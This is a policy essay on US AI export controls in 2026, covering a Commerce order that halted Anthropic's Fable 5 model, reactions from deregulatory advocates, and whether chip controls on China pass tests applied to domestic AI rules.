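Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful models. He had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

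*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose which partners get the model next. The agencies had 60 days to set this up, so the review didn't have to exist yet when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

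Deregulatory advocates mostly found the order tolerable. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance noted that it did not require new models to be approved the way drugs are. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who had argued against licensing four days earlier, called the order "a step in the right direction", according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Sacks rejected the fear that the order could grow into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quoted him as saying that it "expressly forbids the creation" of new licensing.

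Section 3(c) of the order says only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for models. Section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing powers untouched, including BIS's power to require export licences. The June 12 letter therefore contradicted the order's spirit but not its text, and any advocate who took comfort from the disclaimer had overlooked BIS's existing power.

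### How deregulatory advocates responded

Writing for Cato the next day, Frazier (2026) argued in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* that the order failed four ordinary tests of lawful government: the public learned of it from Anthropic rather than the administration, nobody could have planned for it, its legal basis was doubtful, and a government that treated like cases alike would also have written to the other companies offering models with advanced cyber abilities. The last point also raised suspicion about the motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the company was fighting that label in court. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute.

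Thierer had little sympathy for Anthropic, which he thought had invited regulation for years, but he called the order "truly outrageous" in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, argued that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models, since every model has flaws that need patching. They also predicted that Anthropic would propose a formal licensing system once the controls ended. This prediction was at least half right, since on June 30 the company asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all leading developers.

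As a remedy, they called on Congress to write a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards and civilians in charge. Frazier also wanted a statute. They usually want Congress to stay out of AI, but they asked for a federal law on model safety because they had seen how officials could act without one. None of them asked for a licensing agency.

Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation and soon to join OpenAI, was baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compared the episode to a country with no drug regulator. A company warns that its new medicine is risky, and the government offers a voluntary safety review. The company skips the review and starts selling, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the medicine indefinitely.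 Within weeks, the country goes from "implausibly laissez-faire" rules to ones that almost every expert finds too strict. The analogy supports settling some rules before the first scare, contrary to the principle of permissionless innovation.

Sacks, who had left his White House post, defended the order. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" used the export control after Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and the order a misunderstanding.

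Andreessen's view is less clear, and there is too little evidence to list him as a supporter. Ball accused him of calling the controls "based", internet slang for admirably bold, after years of treating much milder Biden rules as a threat to the industry. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, described an ironic post by Andreessen that had no single conclusion.

By the end of June the disagreement had spread beyond Anthropic. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the "pro-AI movement is splintering" over whether national security should outweigh keeping American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Sacks had supported the June 12 order, but he objected when the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its next model, GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump's strategy was to win the race through innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our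 peril." The two positions can be reconciled, since he had defended the order as a last resort against a company that wouldn't fix a known fault, and nobody had accused OpenAI of that.

### Which objections apply to chips as well?

The complaints about procedure also apply to some chip controls. BIS has sent private letters about chips for years, and Nvidia was no more able to plan for the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 than Anthropic was for the order of June 12. But most chip controls are in published rules with a numerical threshold that applies equally to Nvidia and AMD, and no such threshold existed for Fable 5. Someone who objects to the secrecy and surprise of the June order should therefore object to chip controls imposed by private letter, but need not object to those in published rules.

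The speech objection to the order hardly applies to chips such as the H200, because a chip doesn't express anything. Chilson and Thierer cited critics who saw the order as a prior restraint on expression, and the Legion Legaltech suit included the argument that the model and its answers are informational material. Even Ball doubted that a speech claim against the order would succeed.

The commercial objection also applies to controls on friendly countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* quotes Ball as saying that the order undercut the government's programme to sell packages of American AI abroad. An industry source added that foreign customers would hesitate to buy a product that Washington could switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised borderless access.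 Z.ai must have built the model well before June 12, so the order helped the company market the model but did not prompt its development.

Sacks had made much the same complaint about the diffusion rule, which he thought would push friendly countries towards Huawei. The complaint is weaker against a ban on selling chips to China, because the ban is meant to stop those sales. Only someone who thinks America gains from Chinese dependence on Nvidia would consider losing them strategically harmful.

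Deregulatory advocates oppose, in principle, making anyone ask permission before harm has occurred. Those who support chip controls make an exception for technology that a hostile army might use, and Lutnick gave that reason for the letter. If they would deny China a Blackwell chip because its military might use it, they can hardly object in principle to denying the same military a model that is unusually good at hacking, though they can object to denying that model to Britain.

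McGuire, who supports strict chip controls, took roughly this position. *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that he called targeted controls on access to models "prudent", but thought it highly questionable to cover all countries without warning and "just absurd" to include foreigners living in America. So the case for chip controls extends to models, but it supports only a much narrower order than the one Lutnick signed.

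In defending the controls, Sacks described a company that had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and a government that wanted a fault repaired. This defence doesn't depend on foreign rivals in the same way, because an American criminal could exploit a fault in the safeguards as easily as a Russian one. His reasoning would justify a safety recall inside the United States, a power that deregulatory advocates have mostly tried to keep away from AI regulators.

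The episode doesn't seem to have weakened support for chip controls, since the Senate moved to put three chip bills into the defence bill after it, and the Foundation for American Innovation's letter also came later. Anthropic still supported the controls too. In September it left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that had urged Congress to drop those bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

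### Had the power become prior approval at home?

The export control went beyond exports by taking the product away from Americans too. The letter covered users abroad and, through the deemed-export rule, foreigners inside the United States. A company that can't tell those foreigners from Americans has to cut off both. If AI companies learn to check nationality, Americans would keep their access under a similar order, though, as Ball noted, they might have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

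Still, the June 12 order was a recall, issued three days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 without asking anyone for permission. The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 was closer to prior approval. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this wasn't the long-term arrangement OpenAI wanted.

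The limits ended in early July. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that releasing a model needs no permission. The official was legally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best products overnight, and Fable 5 was still off the market when the request was made, circumstances in which a company would find it hard to refuse. Kahn (2026) described the result in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* as "essentially a licensing regime" that the government officially denied having.

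That fairly describes three weeks in June and July, but two cases are weak evidence of a settled system. The order also partly supports Ball's earlier worry that export rules could be used to set domestic policy indirectly, though he was thinking of security standards for data centres rather than a private letter to one company.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes limits on the power to suspend a widely used model. Before a suspension, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have helped in June, when the shutdown lasted nineteen days, but the written finding might have helped because Commerce would have had to set out its evidence and Anthropic could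 have answered it.

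## Do the controls pass the tests set for domestic AI rules?

The Atlantic Council's proposal would make officials set out their evidence of harm before suspending an AI model. Deregulatory advocates ask for that and more before they accept a new AI rule at home. They have no agreed list, but their arguments against licensing, SB 1047 and state AI laws come down to five tests:

1. Someone has shown a real harm that existing law doesn't deal with.
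2. The benefits of the rule exceed its costs, including lost innovation.
3. No less restrictive measure would work as well.
4. People can't easily evade the rule.
5. The rule is unlikely to keep growing.

The US government has controlled exports of AI chips as a class for four years, so the controls now have a record to judge. They do best on the test of benefits, if the benefit is computing power that China doesn't have, and worst on the tests of evasion and growth.

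### Has anyone shown the harm?

The most concrete recent evidence is a criminal case from March 2026. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Super Micro's buyers reportedly included two Chinese universities with close ties to the army, both of which were already on the Entity List.

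If the reports are right, institutions with military ties want the chips and can get them, but the reports don't show that the Chinese army has used them to hurt anyone. Feith also called Anthropic's Mythos a warning about cyberattacks and expected similar moments in biology. People who want domestic rules make the same forecast about American models, and deregulatory advocates don't usually accept it as a demonstrated harm.

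So the controls fail the strict version of this test but pass a weaker one, which requires only that the government have good reason to distrust the buyer and that the product be useful for war. Governments have long applied the weaker version to arms sales, and Feith pointed out that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

### How much computing power do the controls deny China?

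Feith testified that in 2026 American companies would produce about 6.89 million "B300-equivalents" and Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000. One B300-equivalent has the same TPP as one B300, a top Nvidia chip of the Blackwell generation. On these figures, American companies would produce 43 to 111 times as much TPP as Huawei.

He took the numbers from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a paper by the Institute for Progress. They are projections from October 2025, not a count of chips. For the American side, IFP worked in three steps:

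- From Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue and estimated prices, it put the company's 2025 production at 2.31 million B300-equivalents. That brought the total stock of Nvidia chips to 3.34 million.
- It assumed that the stock would grow 2.3 times in 2026, to 7.68 million, so Nvidia would make 4.34 million that year.
- Nvidia was using 63 percent of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC that nearly all American AI chips need, so IFP divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to get 6.89 million.

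The estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth. If Nvidia's stock only doubled, the same method would give 5.3 million. The range for Huawei comes from two analysts, one of whom expected its output to fall in 2026 while the other expected it to rise. Both relied mostly on estimates of factory capacity.

IFP then estimated how much computing power each country would get. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips, or 5.17 million, and that all Chinese chipmakers together would produce 167,000. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would get 31 times as much computing power as China.

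That ratio probably overstates the American lead, because TPP fully counts the newest chips' speed at 4 bits. Under IFP's conversion, a B300 equals about 3.8 H100s, while Epoch AI, a research group that compares chips at 8 bits, counts it as about 2.5. Epoch's conversion would reduce the 31-fold lead to roughly 20-fold.

Later evidence suggests that IFP's estimate for Huawei was only slightly low. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, Epoch, September 2026) put Huawei's total output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, while IFP's most generous figure implies a twenty-seventh. Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of its new 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Feith said the 950PR still lagged behind the H100. Even if it matched the H100, 750,000 of them would equal only about 200,000 B300s by IFP's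 measure.

The gap may not close soon either. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories learn to make it. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

Data centres offer another way to compare the two countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat those could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings could draw 286 megawatts, and three of them were running. Huawei's sales figures suggested which chips were in the racks. They estimated the site's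 computing power as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

Comparing one pair of sites can't measure a national gap, since China could spread its chips over many smaller centres. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That finding seems inconsistent with a July report, relayed by James (2026) in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt centre using only Chinese chips. Z.ai had switched on only part of it, but the full site would draw more than three times as much power as Horinger's four buildings can draw.

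Chinese developers also report the shortage. Feith cited leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms who had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Their statements are more believable because a shortage is awkward to admit to customers and investors. But American developers also complain about scarce chips, and Chinese executives who do so publicly may be seeking Beijing's permission to import them.

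None of this isolates the effect of the controls. Nvidia was well ahead of Huawei before 2022, so part of the gap would exist anyway. The best clue is a lapse in enforcement. Through 2024, Huawei reportedly got TSMC to make 2.9 million processor dies for it illicitly, which IFP estimates is enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents. That is nearly twice the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. Access to a good foreign factory would evidently give China a lot more computing power, so the rules that block that access probably matter. This supports controls on manufacturing more than controls on Nvidia's finished chips.

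A large lead in chips has also produced only a small lead in models. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, the law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) put recent Chinese models only a few months behind American ones. The gap might be small because China has smuggled and rented chips, or because the best American labs are easy to follow.

### What happened when Washington allowed the H200?

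Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China created a partial natural experiment. If the American ban had been the only thing keeping the chips out, large numbers should have arrived once it ended.

Chinese authorities told big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. Feith testified that China had received no H200s as of April. Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that in early July Beijing was considering letting companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had asked for. A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

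By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China in its third quarter, before it stopped selling H200s there, and that the money came from licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. IFP puts the 2025 price of one H200 at $40,000 to $55,000, so $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 of them. Khawam had thought the January rule would allow nearly 900,000.

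For most of 2026, therefore, Beijing probably did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. Supporters of the controls hadn't expected this. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. His arithmetic may be right, but Beijing would not allow nearly that many. IFP had predicted that Chinese limits on Nvidia chips would be short-lived or would ease, because Huawei couldn't meet demand. The limits had eased slightly by August.

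The episode doesn't much support the market-share argument either. Too few H200s arrived to show whether American chips would take customers from Huawei, but Huawei clearly had more customers than it could supply. It expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, and the price of its 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 percent. In September it shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't satisfy demand at home, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

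The experiment was heavily confounded. Each H200 came with a 25 percent charge and a list of conditions, and Chinese companies could rent or smuggle better chips. Feith suggested that some people in Beijing were holding out for Blackwells. Nvidia decided to stop selling H200s to China days after Huang resigned and one day after BIS filed tighter rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), so the decision wasn't purely a response to Chinese demand.

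More importantly, Beijing was choosing after seven years of American restrictions, which had given it good reason not to depend on American chips. If the United States had never imposed them, Chinese companies might have bought millions of American chips, but lifting a control in 2026 doesn't restore the market of 2018. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) says that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls but sped up after 2019, and predicted that H200 sales would not deter it.

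Feith replies that Beijing would have built its own industry anyway. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without facing comparable American export controls. He is right that Beijing would want independence even without the controls. But those industries don't show how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have grown if their customers could have kept buying from Nvidia.

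### What do the controls cost?

The most visible cost of the controls is lost sales, which may come to $50 billion a year for Nvidia in China. By the earlier break-even formula, the controls would have to cut the yearly chance of a $15 trillion disaster by a third of a percentage point to offset that loss.

But the lost revenue overstates the cost, because Nvidia would have spent money making the chips, and while factories are full it can sell their output to someone else. IFP calculated that if the supply of high-bandwidth memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. In such a shortage, the controls increase the computing power available to everyone else.

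Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost Chinese sales may not reduce output while factories are full. They argue that the harm comes later, because companies base their research spending on the sales they expect years ahead. They cite Federal Reserve researchers who found that the chip controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese buyers had turned to other suppliers. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites an April 2024 New York Fed study with similar findings, but its main concern is American toolmakers.

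A fall in market value measures how much profit investors expect to lose, not how much research is cancelled. Bloomfield and Gordon infer the loss of research from economic studies of how companies respond to larger markets, without putting a figure on it. They are probably right about the direction, but the worldwide AI boom has almost certainly raised Nvidia's research spending far more than lost sales to China have lowered it. The inference is safer for a toolmaker that sells much of its output to Chinese factories.

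The controls may also have reduced American developers' influence abroad. A company that is short of chips has a reason to build models that need less computing power, and to publish them so that users supply the computing power. Chinese open-weight models gained a large share of OpenRouter's traffic while the controls were in force, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models. The controls needn't have caused the growth of Chinese open-weight models, because a company with plenty of chips may publish its models too, as Meta did.

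The evidence does not establish whether the controls' benefits exceed their costs. The controls have probably kept a great deal of computing power from China, at a cost of perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, but nobody has shown how much safer that has made Americans. A state would have trouble persuading a deregulatory advocate to support an AI law on this evidence. American Action Forum does apply a cost-benefit test to export controls, and wants Congress to weigh the harm that newer control bills would do to innovation against the foreign capabilities they would limit.

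### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first estimated how many chips had left legitimate supply chains by adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations, allowing for some false or exaggerated allegations, and scaling up the total on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. It then estimated how many chips had arrived in China by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

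The one-quarter figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the total is very sensitive to it. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from just two cases, those of Super Micro and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia partner. The Super Micro indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the roughly 136,000 chips the company imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at the company's sites, which doesn't prove smuggling.

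Even modest smuggling matters, because China makes so few advanced chips itself. IFP estimated that if China smuggled 4 percent of American output in 2026, the American lead would fall from 31-fold to about 11-fold, which is still large.

Chinese companies often didn't need to smuggle chips, because they could legally rent them abroad. After the US restricted H20 exports in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance did more of their training in South-East Asian data centres, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*.

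Feith described another gap in the controls. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025, it apparently also dropped an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which could then buy Blackwell servers in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS did not announce that such sales needed a licence until May 31, 2026. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies use abroad, so the total leakage is larger by an unknown amount.

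The controls therefore failed the evasion test, at least until November 2026. The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies may reduce evasion, but it is only weeks old.

### Why the controls leak and discourage investment

Bloomfield and Gordon blame both the leaks and the lost investment on the fact that the government no longer pays for the technology it wants to control. In 1960 Washington funded 65 percent of American research and development. NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors for the first four years of production. A company that couldn't sell to the Soviet Union had a far better customer in its own government and didn't want to annoy it.

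By 2024 the federal share of research spending had fallen to 19 percent, while businesses paid for 75 percent. In 2022, Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. An export control now works like a tax on the companies that give the United States its lead. These companies lobby against it, and the government swings between strict and lax rules. China stockpiles equipment and rents chips during the lax periods, and American companies can't plan because they don't know how long any policy will last.

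Bloomfield and Gordon would make the controls stricter and give the affected industries tax credits to make up for lost sales. Companies would then have less reason to fight the rules and more money for research. They concede that paying some of the world's richest companies to obey the law looks like a handout, but reply that Congress has targeted subsidies at research before.

The credits might reduce the lobbying, but they would do little about smuggling, since a tax break for Nvidia gives a broker in Malaysia no reason to stop. They would also add a subsidy to a licensing system, so people who dislike both would have to accept both. Still, the credits could appeal to anyone who wants to weigh the controls' costs against their benefits. Shareholders and customers now bear those costs, which are hard to see. A tax credit would put some of them in the federal budget, and Congress would have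 to decide whether the controls were worth the money.

### Narrower rules and growing ones

Whether a less restrictive rule would work depends on what the controls are for. To keep chips from the Chinese army, Washington could ban sales to military buyers and allow all others, as ITIF prefers. The Super Micro case suggests that such a ban would often fail, because the two universities were reportedly already on the Entity List. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, only a broad rule can work. But almost any rule passes this test if its author can define the aim that broadly. A state could defend a licensing law the same way, by saying it wanted fewer powerful AI models.

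The government has also neglected some of its narrower tools. Feith complained that new additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The administration had also shelved a rule covering companies at least half owned by listed ones, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. The controls therefore fail the test that deregulatory advocates set for domestic rules, which is that officials should enforce existing law before writing more of it.

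The controls fail the test on growth more clearly. BIS (2026) justified the November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H200s or 200 B300s. Linked data centres count as one, and operators that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. A data-centre company in Norway may now need to know who ultimately owns its customers and how much computing power they use in total.

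The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its unused control on model weights, so officials do sometimes remove controls. But overall, the controls have expanded. American Action Forum traces their spread from chips to chipmaking tools, then to cloud services, and in 2026 to Anthropic's models. If a state AI law had grown like this in four years, deregulatory advocates would surely use it as a warning.

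### Do supporters apply the tests evenly?

Controls on chipmaking tools do better than controls on chips, mostly because EUV machines are very hard to smuggle. Controls on the older immersion machines have many of the same problems as controls on chips.

| Test | AI chips | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated harm | Fail, unless military interest is enough | Same |
| Benefits above costs | Unproven | Probably pass for EUV; unproven for older machines |
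| Least restrictive means | Fail | Pass for EUV; doubtful for machines that also make ordinary chips |
| Hard to evade | Fail up to November 2026 | Pass for EUV; fail for older machines |
| No growth in scope | Fail | Fail |

Supporters seldom apply these tests to the controls. Feith did respond to the charge that export controls are inconsistent with light-touch rules at home, arguing that free enterprise has never required Americans to sell their most sensitive technology to hostile powers. That is a reason to use a different standard for exports, but it doesn't show that the controls meet the domestic one.

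The difference is clearest in how people respond to evasion. Feith took Chinese smuggling as one of the signs "of a policy that is biting", and recommended six bills, several of them meant to close gaps. When people evade a domestic rule, its opponents usually say that the rule doesn't work and should be repealed. Smuggling shows that someone wants the chips badly, but it doesn't show that the controls are worth having, because people evade bad rules too. Ball has been more even-handed than most, complaining about the growth of the controls even as he reluctantly defended them.
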